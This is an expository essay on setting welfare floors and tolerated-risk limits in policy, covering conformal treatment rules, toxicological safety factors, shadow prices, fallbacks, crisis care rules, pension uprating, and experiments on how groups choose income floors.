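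The central inequality can also show that the worst-affected people did badly, but not that they did well, because a group with a good average may include people with serious losses. To set a limit on how badly they could have done, Lambros and Melo need to assume that nobody falls below their group's average by more than a known amount. In their simulations, the estimate of this amount grew from about 1.08 with four groups to 2.31 with 48, because it depends on the most extreme person in any group. Dividing the population more finely therefore made the limit less useful.

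The results also depend on who is in the population. In another simulation, Lambros and Melo moved half the people in the two groups that did best into the two that did worst, as might happen when a programme expands to poorer areas. The average change for the worst-affected quarter was −0.206 in the new population, compared with an estimate of −0.091 from the original one. They suggest using the worst result across all populations within a chosen distance of the original. A planner who does this also has to choose the distance, and a larger one gives more protection but makes the estimate more pessimistic.

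### A limit on harm to the next person

Even if a planner can't tell exactly who a policy would harm, it may be possible to limit how often it harms people. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, propose a rule for deciding whether to treat each new person, with the guarantee that

Pr(the person gets the treatment and does worse than without it) ≤ α

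In a trial that gives half the participants the treatment at random, the method works as follows:

1. Use part of the data to predict how each kind of person will do with and without the treatment, and score people by how promising the treatment looks for them.
2. In a separate part of the data, mark everyone the treatment could have harmed. A treated person with a bad result might have done well without it, and an untreated person with a good result might have done badly with it.
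3. Count the marked people for whom the treatment looked at least as promising as it does for the new person. Add one to this count and to the total number of people in the comparison, and divide.
4. Treat the new person only if the result is at most α.

With 999 people in the comparison and an α of 2%, the new person gets the treatment if no more than 19 marked people looked at least as promising. The marking overstates harm, because some treated people with bad results would have done badly anyway. To reduce the overstatement, the method uses whichever half of the trial gives the lower estimate for each kind of person. Among the younger people in the benefits example, 15% have bad results under the new system and 95% have good results under the old one, so the method would use the 15% figure.

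The guarantee doesn't require the predictions to be accurate, though poor predictions may lead the planner to treat fewer of the people who would benefit. It does require several other things:

- The outcome is either good or bad, with nothing in between.
- One person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome.
- The new person comes from the same population as the people in the trial.
- The planner knows the probability with which the trial gave each kind of person the treatment.

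The condition that one person's outcome doesn't depend on other people's treatment may fail for public policies. A training course that helps its graduates get jobs may leave fewer jobs for everyone else, and the trial would not measure that harm. If the data come from ordinary records instead of a trial, the guarantee holds only approximately and in large samples. The records must cover everything relevant to who got the treatment, and the planner must have a good model of either the treatment decisions or the outcomes. In some of Jin and Egami's simulations where both models were wrong, the harm rate exceeded the limit.

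Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee limits only the share of the whole population who get the treatment and suffer from it. If α is 2% and the rule treats 10% of people, up to a fifth of those treated could be worse off. The rule could also harm 40% of a minority that makes up 5% of the population. Jin and Egami suggest applying the method separately to each group that needs equal protection, using only that group's data. With the same α, the expected number harmed among 1,000 new people is at most 20, but the actual number could be higher.

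Jin and Egami tested the method on an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of a conspiracy theory. A comparison group had a neutral conversation with the chatbot. They counted the result as good if participants afterwards rated their belief below 50, and set α at 2.5%.

| Who gets the persuasive conversation | People treated, out of 667 | Estimated harm rate | Estimated share with a good result |
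|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |
| 2.5% of people at random | 16 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| People selected for the largest benefit within the limit | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| Everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |

The rule keeps most of the benefit of treating everybody while leaving out 62 people. The harm rates are deliberately high estimates. With so few people in the test, both the fall in harm and the loss of benefit could be due to chance. A person counts as harmed if they would have rated their belief below 50 after the neutral conversation but not after the persuasive one. The same cut-off of 50 applies to everyone's own rating, so the problem of people using scales differently returns.

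The rule limits losses, so it doesn't ensure that people reach a floor. A planner can tie the rule to a floor by counting a result as good when the person is at or above that floor. The rule then limits how many people the policy pushes below the floor. People who would be below it with or without the policy don't count as harmed, so a policy could satisfy the rule while half the population remained below the floor.

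### Dividing a safe dose by ten

Toxicologists face a similar problem because they rarely know who is unusually sensitive to a chemical. They usually set one strict limit for everyone. They find the highest dose that has no observed harmful effect in animals, divide it by ten in case humans are more sensitive than the animals, and commonly divide by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others. If the no-effect dose is 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 0.5.

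The figures go back to 1954, when Arnold Lehman and O. Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration recommended a hundredfold margin of safety for chemicals in food. They chose it by judgement to cover several uncertainties at once, without measurements showing that people differ by a factor of ten. Toxicologists later interpreted the hundred as a factor of ten for differences between species multiplied by a factor of ten for differences between people. They then divided the second ten into two factors of about 3.2, one for how much of a chemical remains in the body and one for how strongly the body reacts to it.

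This division let researchers check part of the factor against data on medicines. In reviews published in the 2000s, Jean-Lou Dorne and colleagues found that 3.2 was generally enough to cover differences in how healthy adults process drugs, but could be too low for newborns and for people with genetic variants that make them slow to clear certain drugs. The factor therefore protects typical adults better than some of the people who most need it. In 1996, the US Congress required regulators to add an extra tenfold margin for infants and children when setting limits for pesticides in food, unless reliable data showed that a different margin would be safe.

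A fixed factor also implies a different tolerated risk for each chemical. Suppose sensitivity follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If about two thirds of people are within a factor of two of the typical person, roughly 1 person in 2,200 is more than ten times as sensitive. If two thirds are within a factor of three, the figure is 1 in 55. Regulators who divide by ten in both cases accept an α of about 0.05% for one chemical and 1.8% for the other, perhaps without realising it.

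One strict limit works well for a pesticide residue, because nobody needs to eat it and people who could tolerate more lose little. It works less well for a medicine, because a dose low enough for the most sensitive patient may be useless to everyone else. Setting the same income floor for everyone is also expensive. In the disability example, raising everyone's income enough to protect the 20 people with the highest costs takes £140,000 a week, 35 times the combined shortfall of the people below the floor.

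## Can the floor be fixed before its effects are known?

A planner often has to announce a floor before knowing which policies will be available. A parliament may write a minimum standard of care into law years before anyone knows what treatments hospitals will have. Meeting the floor may then require almost no sacrifice, require a great deal, or be impossible.

Suppose Ann is ill and Bob is out of work. Both are at 2 on the 0 to 10 scale, and a planner has 8 units of money to spend on them. Each unit raises Bob by 1 point, but what it does for Ann depends on a treatment that doctors are still testing. The planner wants the highest total and has promised that neither will end up below 3. With no floor, Bob could get all the money and the total would be 12.

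| Gain to Ann per unit | Units she needs | Ann | Bob | Total | Cost of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | – | – | – | infeasible |

When the planner makes the promise, it could mean any of these rows.

### What each step costs

The shadow price of a floor is the rate at which total wellbeing falls as the floor rises. It equals −V′(f), where V(f) is the highest total any policy can reach with a floor of f.

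Suppose the treatment raises Ann by 0.5 points per unit until she reaches 4, and by 0.2 after that.

| Floor | Units spent on Ann | Ann | Bob | Total | Shadow price of going higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 12 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| 4.2 | 5 | 4.2 | 5 | 9.2 | 4 |

Raising the floor doesn't lower the total while the floor is below 2, because nobody is that badly off anyway. Between 2 and 4, each extra point for Ann takes 2 points from Bob, so the total falls by 1. Above 4, each extra point for Ann takes 5 from Bob, so the total falls by 4. No floor above about 4.33 is feasible, because that is the highest level both of them can reach together.

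The total loss from a floor can be a poor guide to the loss from raising it further. Raising the floor from 2 to 4 sacrifices 2 points, but raising it from 4 to 4.3 sacrifices another 1.2, rather than the 0.3 that the earlier rate would suggest. The tolerated risk, α, also has a shadow price. In Watts and colleagues' income example, it averaged about $416 per percentage point over the first ten points.

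### A floor as extra weight

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that a floor acts like extra weight on the people it protects. They study AI systems whose decisions affect many people, such as a system that allocates kidneys. The designer maximises a weighted sum of everyone's welfare, with weight wₙ on person n, while keeping each person's welfare Uₙ at or above a floor bₙ. If any version of the system meets all the floors, the best one also maximises

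Σ (wₙ + ηₙ) × Uₙ

with no floors at all, where ηₙ is zero or positive. It can be positive only for someone who is exactly at their floor. The extra weights are the shadow prices of the floors.

The same thing happens with Ann and Bob. At a floor of 3, a unit of money can raise Ann's wellbeing by 0.5 points or Bob's by 1 point, so a planner without a floor would spend it on Ann only if her points counted at least twice as much as his. Her points therefore get an extra weight of 1, which is the floor's shadow price. At a floor of 4.2, her points must count five times as much as Bob's, so the extra weight is 4. Anyone who thinks five times is too much has a reason to reject that floor.

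Fixing a floor in advance doesn't settle how much weight Ann's points will get, and fixing a weight doesn't settle what level she will reach. Suppose the planner promises to count her points three times as much as Bob's. If a unit gives her 0.5 points, the planner raises her to 4. If it gives her only 0.2, the planner gives her no units and she stays at 2. Prioritarians, who rely on weights, have to accept that help may not be worth giving when it takes a great many units. A floor guarantees the help, but sets no limit on how many units it may take.

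Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that the best attainable total is concave in the floors, so the shadow price never falls as a floor rises. A planner who knows only that the shadow price is 1 at a floor of 3 can therefore be sure that raising the floor to 4.2 lowers the total by at least a further 1.2 points. (The actual loss is 1.8.) But the result requires a planner who can blend policies, as an AI system can by choosing between two options with any probability. Suppose that the planner in the earlier example of 1,000 people cannot blend policies and must choose A, with everyone at 6; B, with 950 people at 8 and 50 at 3; or C, with 990 at 7 and ten at 2. If α is zero, raising the floor from 3 to 3.1 lowers the total by 1,750 points, and raising it from there to 6 lowers it no further. A planner who measured the shadow price at a floor of 3.5 would find that it was zero and might conclude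 that the floor had not lowered the total.

The paper suggests four levels for a floor:

- nobody does worse than if the system chose at random
- nobody does worse than under a lottery that lets a randomly drawn person decide
- nobody loses more than a set fraction of the most they could have gained
- everyone gets at least the highest level that the system can guarantee to all

All four floors are certain to be feasible, because each is defined by something the system can do. This helps someone who has to choose a floor in advance, but it also means that none of the four shows whether people have enough. Wojtowicz and colleagues measure welfare as the gain over random choice, so their floors work more like limits on losses. They also average each person's welfare over all the system's decisions, which could hide a single disastrous decision.

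They tested the method on 2,387 people's preferences between chatbot replies. Maximising total welfare left some people worse off than random choice would have, as did the standard training method, which pools everyone's ratings. Floors removed these losses but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of this drop came from protecting a few people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's. These results depend on the assumptions that a fixed list of features captures what people care about and that the designer knows roughly what decisions the system will face.

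### When no policy meets the limit

In *Subgroup Identification and Individualized Treatment Policies*, a tutorial on deciding which patients should get a drug, Xi, Huang and Wang (2026) give an example of a limit that no available rule could meet. A treated patient counts as harmed if the expected benefit is no greater than a margin chosen beforehand, and the limit allows harm to at most 10% of those treated. They simulated 200 trials for each of three cases, in which the drug's effect varied between patients not at all, a little or a lot. No cut-off on predicted benefit met the limit in any of them, or in data from a real HIV trial with 1,578 patients, where the estimated harm rate was 32–34%.

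Xi and colleagues attribute this to the data and the limit, not to the method of learning the rule. But their measure of harm may be partly responsible. Because nobody can observe an individual's expected benefit, Xi and colleagues use a proxy calculated from each patient's own result, which depends heavily on luck. Suppose a drug raises every patient's chance of recovery from 50% to 60%, and half of them get it at random. With a margin of zero, the drug harms nobody. But the proxy would count the 40% of treated patients who didn't recover and the 50% of untreated patients who did as cases of harm, for an apparent harm rate of 45%. A planner should check for this error before abandoning a limit as infeasible.

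The denominator can also determine whether a limit is feasible. A rule that treats a fifth of all patients and harms 40% of them breaks a 10% limit for the treated but meets one for the whole population, because it harms 8% of all patients. Feasibility can depend on time too. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained an AI model to refuse harmful requests. The model met limits of 20% and 10% on harmful answers, but under a 5% limit its estimated rate was still 9% after 80 training steps.

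If a floor really is infeasible, the planner needs a fallback. Take the example of 1,000 people again, with a floor of 6.5 and an α of zero, and suppose everyone's wellbeing is now 2. None of the three policies meets the floor.

| Fallback | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | everyone stays at 2 | the present situation is acceptable, or waiting will bring better options |
| Minimise the summed shortfall | C | the planner can measure shortfalls and add them up across people |
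| Lower the floor as little as possible | A, at a floor of 6 | protecting everyone matters more than the exact level |
| Raise α as little as possible | C, at an α of 1% | the level matters more than protecting everyone |

Doing nothing is a natural fallback for a limit on harm from treatment, because it always meets the limit. Xi and colleagues rule it out by requiring their fallback to achieve some of the possible benefit. In one typical simulation where the effect varied a lot, the least harmful rule still harmed 39% of those treated and achieved 8% of the possible benefit, so it hardly seems worthwhile. Doing nothing is much harder to defend when the floor is on people's level of wellbeing. Here it leaves everybody 4.5 points below the floor, even though every available policy would help most of them.

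A planner who minimised the total shortfall would choose C, at 45 points, over B at 175 and A at 500. But C leaves ten people at 2, while A leaves nobody more than half a point short, so a planner who minimised the largest shortfall would choose A. This fallback therefore requires the planner to decide how much worse a deep shortfall is than a shallow one. Like any rule based only on shortfalls, it also gives no weight to gains above the floor.

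Relaxing the floor or α turns the rule into a competing rule. Lowering the floor until everyone can meet it gives maximin, which makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. Raising α until some policy passes gives Roy's criterion, which minimises the chance of falling below a fixed level. A planner who expects the floor to be infeasible most of the time should choose between those two rules directly, since the fallback will usually determine the policy.

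### Relaxing the rule in a crisis

Hospitals sometimes decide in advance when they will relax a rule. *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez, 2026) discusses crisis standards of care, under which doctors give priority to the patients most likely to survive instead of the sickest. New York State wrote such guidelines for ventilators in 2015, five years before COVID-19 reached the state.

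A rule like this needs a trigger, and Echenique and colleagues show that an obvious one can contradict itself. Suppose a hospital's rule is to maximise patients' average chance of survival in a crisis, when welfare is below 50%, and otherwise to judge welfare by the worse-off patient and help that patient. It has a ventilator that multiplies a patient's chance of survival by 1.5, and two patients whose chances without it are 20% and 60%. Helping the stronger patient gives chances of 20% and 90%, an average of 55%. Helping the weaker patient gives 30% and 60%.

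If the planner treats the situation as a crisis and helps the stronger patient, welfare is 55%, so there was no crisis. If the planner treats it as normal and helps the weaker one, welfare is 30%, so there was a crisis. Neither choice is consistent with the rule.

Echenique and colleagues solve this by changing the priorities gradually. In their simplest version, the welfare level v has to satisfy

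v = (1 − v) × average + v × lowest

so the worst-off patient counts for more as welfare rises. Helping the stronger patient then scores 0.41 and helping the weaker 0.39, so the ventilator goes to the stronger. If the patients' chances were 50% and 65% to start with, the scores would be 0.60 and 0.67, and it would go to the weaker. A hospital could avoid the contradiction more simply by tying the switch to something it knows before it allocates anything, such as the number of ventilators per patient.

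A crisis doesn't obviously justify weakening the protection of the worst off. Echenique and colleagues also describe the opposite rule, which gives the worst off more priority as welfare falls, and point to governments that responded to crises by moving education spending towards vulnerable students. Weakening the protection makes most sense when helping the worst off achieves very little, as with a patient who will probably die even on a ventilator, and less sense when everyone has become poorer but a given amount of money still does the most good for the poorest.

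### Blocking actions that could break the floor

Another approach is to fix a floor in advance and check every later decision against it. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, propose this for an AI agent that makes public decisions such as setting tax rates. They call the agent's policy safe if, for every action it might take,

E[the most future welfare that any later policy could achieve] ≥ ω

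with probability at least 1 − δ. Here ω is the floor, δ is the tolerated chance of error, and future welfare adds up society's welfare over all later periods, with distant ones counting for less. The aim is to keep the agent from leading society into a state from which nobody could recover, even if the action looks good in the short term.

The method works with any agent, including one whose reasoning nobody understands:

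1. A model of the world predicts what society might look like after each possible action and for several steps beyond.
2. A sample of people, the assessors, report how good each predicted state would be for them.
3. The method combines their answers into a score for each action and blocks every action below a required score.
4. The agent chooses among the remaining actions. If none remains, it stops acting.

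The required score is higher than ω because the score could be wrong. Suppose the measure of welfare is average wellbeing from 0 to 10, and each year counts for 90% as much as the year before. A society that stays at 10 for ever scores 100, and a floor equivalent to a constant average of 4 is an ω of 40. The required score is

0.9 × 40 + 10 + m = 46 + m

The 10 is the most welfare the action could produce in its first year. The method sets this amount aside so that a quick gain can't hide a later disaster. The margin m covers errors in the model and the sampling.

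A poor model makes the margin m so large that the agent can do nothing. With these figures, predicting a 49% chance of something whose true chance is 50% adds 20 to m. The required score is then at least 66, so the method blocks even an action that would keep average wellbeing at 6.5 for ever. Predicting 47% adds about 60, which raises the required score to 106. The highest possible score is 100, so the method blocks every action. These errors are tiny for economic forecasts, and m depends on the model's worst error in any situation. Giving more weight to the future makes the problem worse. If each year counts for 95% as much as the last, the same error adds four times as much to m, while the highest possible score only doubles.

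Berdoz and Wattenhofer recognise that an inaccurate model will leave few or no permitted actions. They say that if the agent stops, society is very probably not in a destructive state at that moment. But a government that stops setting taxes or answering emergencies still affects people, and conditions can then get worse. A planner who used this method would need a human authority or a standing policy to take over.

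Even when it works, the method protects less than a floor for each person does. If society's welfare is the average, a policy that puts half the population at 0 and half at 10 averages 5 and passes a floor of 4. The definition also concerns the welfare that some later policy could still achieve, so the agent could leave everyone at 2 year after year and still count as safe, as long as a much better policy was always available. The method is therefore best suited to preventing irreversible disasters, and a planner who wants to protect individuals needs a separate limit.

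### Why a sample can miss the worst-off person

One apparent solution is to measure society's welfare by its worst-off member, so that the limit on welfare becomes a floor for everyone. Berdoz and Wattenhofer exclude this measure from their main results because a sample of assessors may not include that person. If one of N people is uniquely badly off, a random sample of n people misses them with probability

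1 − n/N

A sample of 100 from a population of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing a particular person, and the planner would have to ask 950 people to reduce that chance to 5%. The same sample is adequate for estimating the average, because one person hardly affects the average.

The more people there are below the floor, the less likely a sample is to miss them all. If ten of the 1,000 people are below it, a sample of 100 misses all of them about 35% of the time, and if fifty are, less than 1% of the time. This is a practical reason to choose a positive α. A sample of 10,000 can show fairly reliably whether more than 2% of a country's people are below the floor, but it can't show that nobody is. Even if nobody in the sample were, about 0.03% of the population could still be below the floor, which is 20,000 people in a country of 67 million. These calculations assume that everybody is equally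 likely to take part. People who are homeless or too ill to answer the door are probably less likely to, so the real chance of missing the worst off is higher.

### Committing early or revising later

The case for fixing the floor and α early is that a planner who chooses them late can make almost any policy acceptable. A minister who likes policy B, which leaves 5% of people at 3, can make it acceptable by proposing an α of 5% or a floor of 3. For medical trials, Xi and colleagues similarly recommend fixing the margin that defines harm before seeing the data, choosing a tolerance of 5–10% when designing the trial, and keeping it for every analysis of the same outcome. Only the cut-off for treating a patient should adapt to the results. A government can likewise keep its standard fixed and adjust the policy to meet it.

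Planners may need to revise a floor because nobody can foresee how much it will lower total wellbeing. Suppose that bringing Ann up to 3 is worth a loss of at most 2 points in the total. If the loss turns out to be 4, a planner who keeps the promise gives up 2 points too many. But a planner who is free to revise may give in to pressure from Bob and drop the floor even when the loss is only 1, giving up a benefit worth 2 points to avoid losing 1. If the planner always gave in, commitment would be better whenever a loss of 1 was more than twice as likely as a loss of 4. Few planners could estimate those chances well, but the comparison shows why commitment suits floors with fairly predictable losses, and why it is more valuable when the people who bear the loss have more political influence than the people the floor protects.

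A government can also commit to an exception. It might promise to keep the floor unless doing so lowers total wellbeing by more than 2 points for each point gained by the people below it. This gives the right answer for Ann however large the loss is, but the floor no longer has absolute priority. The exception also depends on an honest estimate of the loss, which people who want to lower the floor have reason to exaggerate. An independent estimate would help, and so would a rule that a lower floor applies only to later policies, so that nobody can lower it to rescue a policy that has already failed. These safeguards depend on who has the authority to revise the floor.

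A fixed floor needs a fixed fallback. Xi and colleagues' 10% limit was firm, but no rule met it, so the fallback determined the outcome in every case.

### Uprating

A floor set in money loses value as prices rise, so most governments regularly revise it by a formula, a practice called uprating. An uprating rule is a compromise between commitment and revision, because the figure changes but nobody has to decide each year by how much.

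The choice of index makes a large difference over time. If prices rise by 3% a year and earnings by 4%, a floor of £200 a week reaches £361 after twenty years if it follows prices and £438 if it follows earnings. Linking the floor to prices keeps its purchasing power constant but lets it fall relative to earnings, so planners again have to choose between a fixed and a relative floor when they set the uprating rule.

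Raising the floor each year by the higher of two indices can push it above the level either index alone would produce. Suppose prices rise by 5% and earnings by 1% in one year, and the figures are reversed in the next. Either index alone would take the floor from £200 to £212.10, but using the higher of the two each year takes it to £220.50. Britain's "triple lock" works this way, raising the state pension by the highest of earnings growth, price inflation and 2.5%.

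Governments can also suspend an uprating rule, so it holds only as long as the legislature is willing to keep it. The triple lock would have raised pensions by about 8% in April 2022, because earnings had rebounded after the pandemic. The government reasonably argued that the earnings figure was distorted, and Parliament set aside the earnings part for a year. Pensions rose by 3.1% instead, in line with prices the previous September. By April, prices were rising by 9% a year, and pensioners' real incomes fell because the price figure was seven months out of date. An uprating rule therefore needs recent data or a later correction.

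### Trying several floors before choosing

A planner who doesn't know what must be given up to meet a floor can work out the best policy for each of many floors and compare them. In *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Vamplew, Foale and colleagues recommend this for reinforcement learning, a method of training software by rewarding good results. The designer trains a set of policies for different goals and lets the user choose, instead of fixing the goal and training one policy. Arzac gave investors much the same advice.

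Vamplew and colleagues' example is a mining company that could gamble on a promising new site but might then fail to deliver what it has promised its customers. Treating the contracts as unbreakable may be too strict, since the managers might accept a breach for a large enough gain. The managers know the contractual penalty but not how much a breach would damage the company's reputation. Suppose normal mining earns 100, while the gamble has an even chance of earning 300 or 20, with a penalty of 30 if it fails. If h is the cost to the company's reputation, the gamble is worth

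160 − 0.5 × (30 + h)

on average, which is more than 100 as long as h is below 90. The managers don't need an exact figure for h. They need only decide whether it is more or less than 90.

Sensitivity analysis applies the same idea to a floor by showing which changes in the numbers would change the choice. A small table can show the full result for policies A, B and C.

| Floor | α of 0 | α of 2% | α of 5% |
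|---|---|---|---|
| up to 3 | B | B | B |
| above 3, up to 6 | A | C | B |
| above 6, up to 7 | none | C | B |
| above 7, up to 8 | none | none | B |

People who accept an α of 5% don't need to agree on a floor, because B is best at any floor up to 8. People who accept 2% only have to agree that the floor is above 3 and no higher than 7. At zero tolerance, whether any policy is admissible depends on whether the floor is 6 or 6.5.

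The table also makes it easy for anyone who prefers B to cheat by picking a floor and an α that permit it. The planner can reduce this risk by announcing a range for each number, with reasons, before calculating the results. If the announced ranges are 3.5 to 5 for the floor and 1% to 3% for α, the answer is always C. If the range for α also included zero, the choice would be between A and C, and the planner would have to decide whether protecting the last ten people was worth 950 points of total wellbeing.

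## What floors do people choose when they are asked?

A planner who doesn't want to choose the floor's range alone can ask other people. Political scientists have asked small groups to choose a rule for sharing out income before any member knew how much they would get. British researchers have asked members of the public to list, item by item, what a household needs. In both cases people readily agreed that there should be a floor, but whom the researchers asked and how they asked affected its level much more than they affected this agreement.

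### Choosing a rule without knowing your own income

Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer published the first of these experiments in 1987, with Cheryl Eavey. *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer 1992) reports 98 sessions with students in Canada, the United States and Poland. Frohlich and Oppenheimer wanted to know what people choose when they have to be impartial, so they tried to make participants impartial by keeping them ignorant of their own future incomes. Rawls had argued that people in that position would make the worst-off as well off as possible, and the economist John Harsanyi had argued that they would maximise the average. Frohlich and Oppenheimer expected participants to do neither.

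A standard session had five students and went as follows:

1. The students read a booklet about four principles for distributing income, ranked them, and took a test to show that they understood them.
2. Each student applied a principle to four sets of incomes and drew a slip that put them in an income class at random. They received $1 for every $10,000 of income, and the slip showed what they would have received under the other principles.
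3. The group discussed the principles for as long as it liked, which was about 25 minutes on average, and then voted by secret ballot. A principle needed everyone's vote.
4. If the group agreed, the researchers paid it from a set of incomes that fitted its principle, again assigning each student to a class at random. If it didn't, they used any set at random.

The four principles were to maximise the lowest income, maximise the average, maximise the average with no income below a floor, and maximise the average while limiting the gap between richest and poorest. Groups could also propose their own principles. Any group that wanted a floor or a limit on the gap had to name the amount. The third principle is the risk-constrained rule applied to income instead of wellbeing, with a tolerated risk, α, of zero.

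A practice problem in the booklet shows how the principles differ. It has five income classes, and the averages below assume the classes are equally large.

| | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest income | $32,000 | $28,000 | $31,000 | $21,000 |
| Lowest income | $12,000 | $13,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 |
| Average | $21,600 | $20,000 | $21,200 | $18,200 |

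Maximising the lowest income selects distribution 4, and maximising the average selects distribution 1. A group that maximises the average subject to an income floor gets distribution 1 if the floor is $12,000 or less, distribution 3 if it is above $12,000 but no more than $14,000, and distribution 4 if it is between $14,000 and $15,000.

The stakes were small, as a student in distribution 1 would have received between $1.20 and $3.20. Payments in the group stage were larger. In some sessions, the researchers gave each student a $40 credit and asked the group to choose how to divide deductions from those credits.

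### Agreement on a floor, and disagreement about its level

Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, 63 (78%) chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing a floor. Ten chose to maximise the average without a floor, seven to limit the income gap, and only one to maximise the lowest income. Another seven groups, all in Poland, failed to agree; moderators there ended a session as soon as the students deadlocked. The researchers imposed a principle in the remaining ten sessions.

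The amounts varied much more than the choice of principle. Two groups in Maryland tied their floor to the average income, and the other 61 named a figure.

| Site | Groups | Mean floor | Median floor | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 10 | $11,272 | $10,500 | $2,608 |
| Manitoba | 13 | $10,269 | $10,500 | $2,962 |
| Maryland | 29 | $10,983 | $11,850 | $3,901 |
| Poland | 9 | $19,733 | $21,600 | $4,413 |

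The lowest floor was $2,000 and the highest was $24,000. The North American averages were slightly above $10,000, which Frohlich and Oppenheimer give as the hypothetical poverty level. The Polish average was nearly twice as high.

Some of the agreement within North America may come from the experiment's materials. Eleven groups set the floor at exactly $10,000 and nine at exactly $12,000, together a third of all the figures. These are natural round numbers, but they are also the two floors on the sample slip that Frohlich and Oppenheimer reprint from the second stage. A group with no firm view could have picked a number it had already seen.

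Frohlich and Oppenheimer found that age, income and other background characteristics didn't predict a group's floor. Its members' general support for redistribution did, accounting for 44% of the variation, or 57% when combined with the site. They conclude that people reach the principle of having a floor through impartial reasoning, but settle the amount by bargaining, as they put different weights on need, on what earners are entitled to, and on incentives to work.

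A simpler explanation for part of the contrast is that the principle doesn't specify how high the floor should be. Someone who cares mostly about the average can support a low floor, while someone who cares mostly about the worst-off can support a high one. One participant noticed that a high enough floor amounts to maximising the lowest income. Groups that set floors of $2,000 and $24,000 count as agreeing on a principle, though they might have chosen opposite policies.

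Unanimous votes also conceal some disagreement, since only 20 of the 76 groups that reached unanimity chose a principle that was every member's favourite. About 57% of students ranked the floor first right after reading about it. That share hardly changed before the discussion, then rose to 70% after the vote. In sessions where the researchers imposed the principle without discussion, support stayed at half. Frohlich and Oppenheimer take this as a sign that discussion makes people think impartially. But students who had just voted for a rule may also have wanted to sound consistent, and a majority already preferred the floor before the discussion.

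### How much the wording mattered

The researchers tested whether the experiment's framing affected the results. Removing every reference to justice changed the average floor in Maryland from $12,125 to $12,413. In Manitoba, groups that shared out losses from the $40 credit chose an average floor of $10,167, compared with $10,357 for groups that shared out gains. When the practice problems had lower minimum incomes and higher maximum incomes, the average floor in Maryland was $9,770 instead of $12,125.

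None of these differences is statistically significant, but each comparison involves only 7 to 13 groups. The last difference is a drop of 19%, and a real effect of that size could easily go undetected in ten groups. It also runs against Frohlich and Oppenheimer's expectation that harsher minimum incomes would make students more protective of the people at the bottom. The results are reasonable evidence that the popularity of a floor doesn't depend on the word "justice", but much weaker evidence that framing doesn't affect the amount.

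### What the results show against Rawls

The results count against the prediction that people who don't know their future income will choose to maximise the lowest income. Only one group in 81 did so, and after the discussions only 4% of students ranked that option first. Frohlich and Oppenheimer quote a good explanation from the philosopher R. M. Hare. People insure their houses because losing one would be a calamity, but they don't spend all they can on making the worst case as good as possible.

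Rawls's argument is harder to refute this way, because it concerns what people would have reason to choose when their whole lives are at stake. Someone who gambles on a few dollars, or even $40, might be much more careful with their whole life. The students also knew who they were. Many groups worried that a high floor would discourage people from working or getting a degree, although in the sessions without a work task a random draw decided everyone's income. They seem to have been thinking about real societies. That makes the results more relevant to policy, but it also means that they brought their own expectations of success, like the student who planned on "making a hell of a lot of money" after fifty.

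The booklet may have put some students off Rawls's principle too. It described the principle as based only on the worst-off individual, and as allowing nobody's income to rise unless the incomes of the very poorest rose as well. It left out the equal liberties and fair opportunities that Rawls ranks above the distribution of income, so the students compared only one part of his theory with rival principles.

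The experiments support Rawls's complaint that people who favour a floor leave its level to intuition. The groups had to rely on intuition and bargaining, and the highest floor they chose was twelve times the lowest.

### Who speaks and how the group votes

Christopher Karpowitz, Tali Mendelberg and colleagues later repeated the experiment to find out how a group's make-up and voting rule affect the outcome. *The Deliberative Justice Project* reports that the 470 participants, aged 18 to 78, worked in 94 groups of five. They were students and local residents at two American sites, a small university in the north-east and a large one in the west. The researchers randomly varied the number of women in a group from none to five, and rolled a die to decide whether it needed a majority or a unanimous vote. Participants voted on a principle before they knew what their task would be. They then earned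 money by correcting spelling mistakes, and the researchers redistributed it as the chosen principle required.

The participants in *Does Descriptive Representation Facilitate Women's Distinctive Voice?* were older and more varied than those in the earlier experiments, but they also favoured a floor, giving it an average rank of 1.59 out of four before the discussion. Only 11% ranked maximising the lowest income first, close to the 10% in the earlier experiments, and 16% preferred no taxes or redistribution at all. The groups guaranteed an average minimum of $27,074, but the amounts ranged from $0 to $50,000. The standard deviation was 31% of the average, not much less than the 36% in Maryland a generation earlier.

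In groups of five, where an equal share of the talking would be 20%, actual shares ranged from 1% to 58%. The team reported in 2012 that in most mixed groups women spoke for less than three quarters as long as men. The gap disappeared when groups with many women decided by majority vote and when groups with few women had to decide unanimously. A likely reason is that four men who need only three votes can ignore the one woman in the group, but have to listen to her if they need her agreement.

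The number of women in a group also affected what the women talked about. The researchers counted words about children, families, the poor and the needy, which they called care issues. Such words made up about 11 of every 1,000 that participants spoke. The table gives estimates for mixed groups.

| Estimated effect | Majority vote | Unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| Each additional woman, on women's use of care words per 1,000 | +4.0 | −0.1 |
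| A majority of women, on the floor | +$3,578 | +$87 |
| A majority of liberals, on the floor | +$42 | +$8,296 |

Under majority voting, women talked more about care when they outnumbered the men, and their groups set a floor about $3,600 higher. The increase is about 18% of $20,247, the floor the model predicts for a group at the reference site with neither a female nor a liberal majority.

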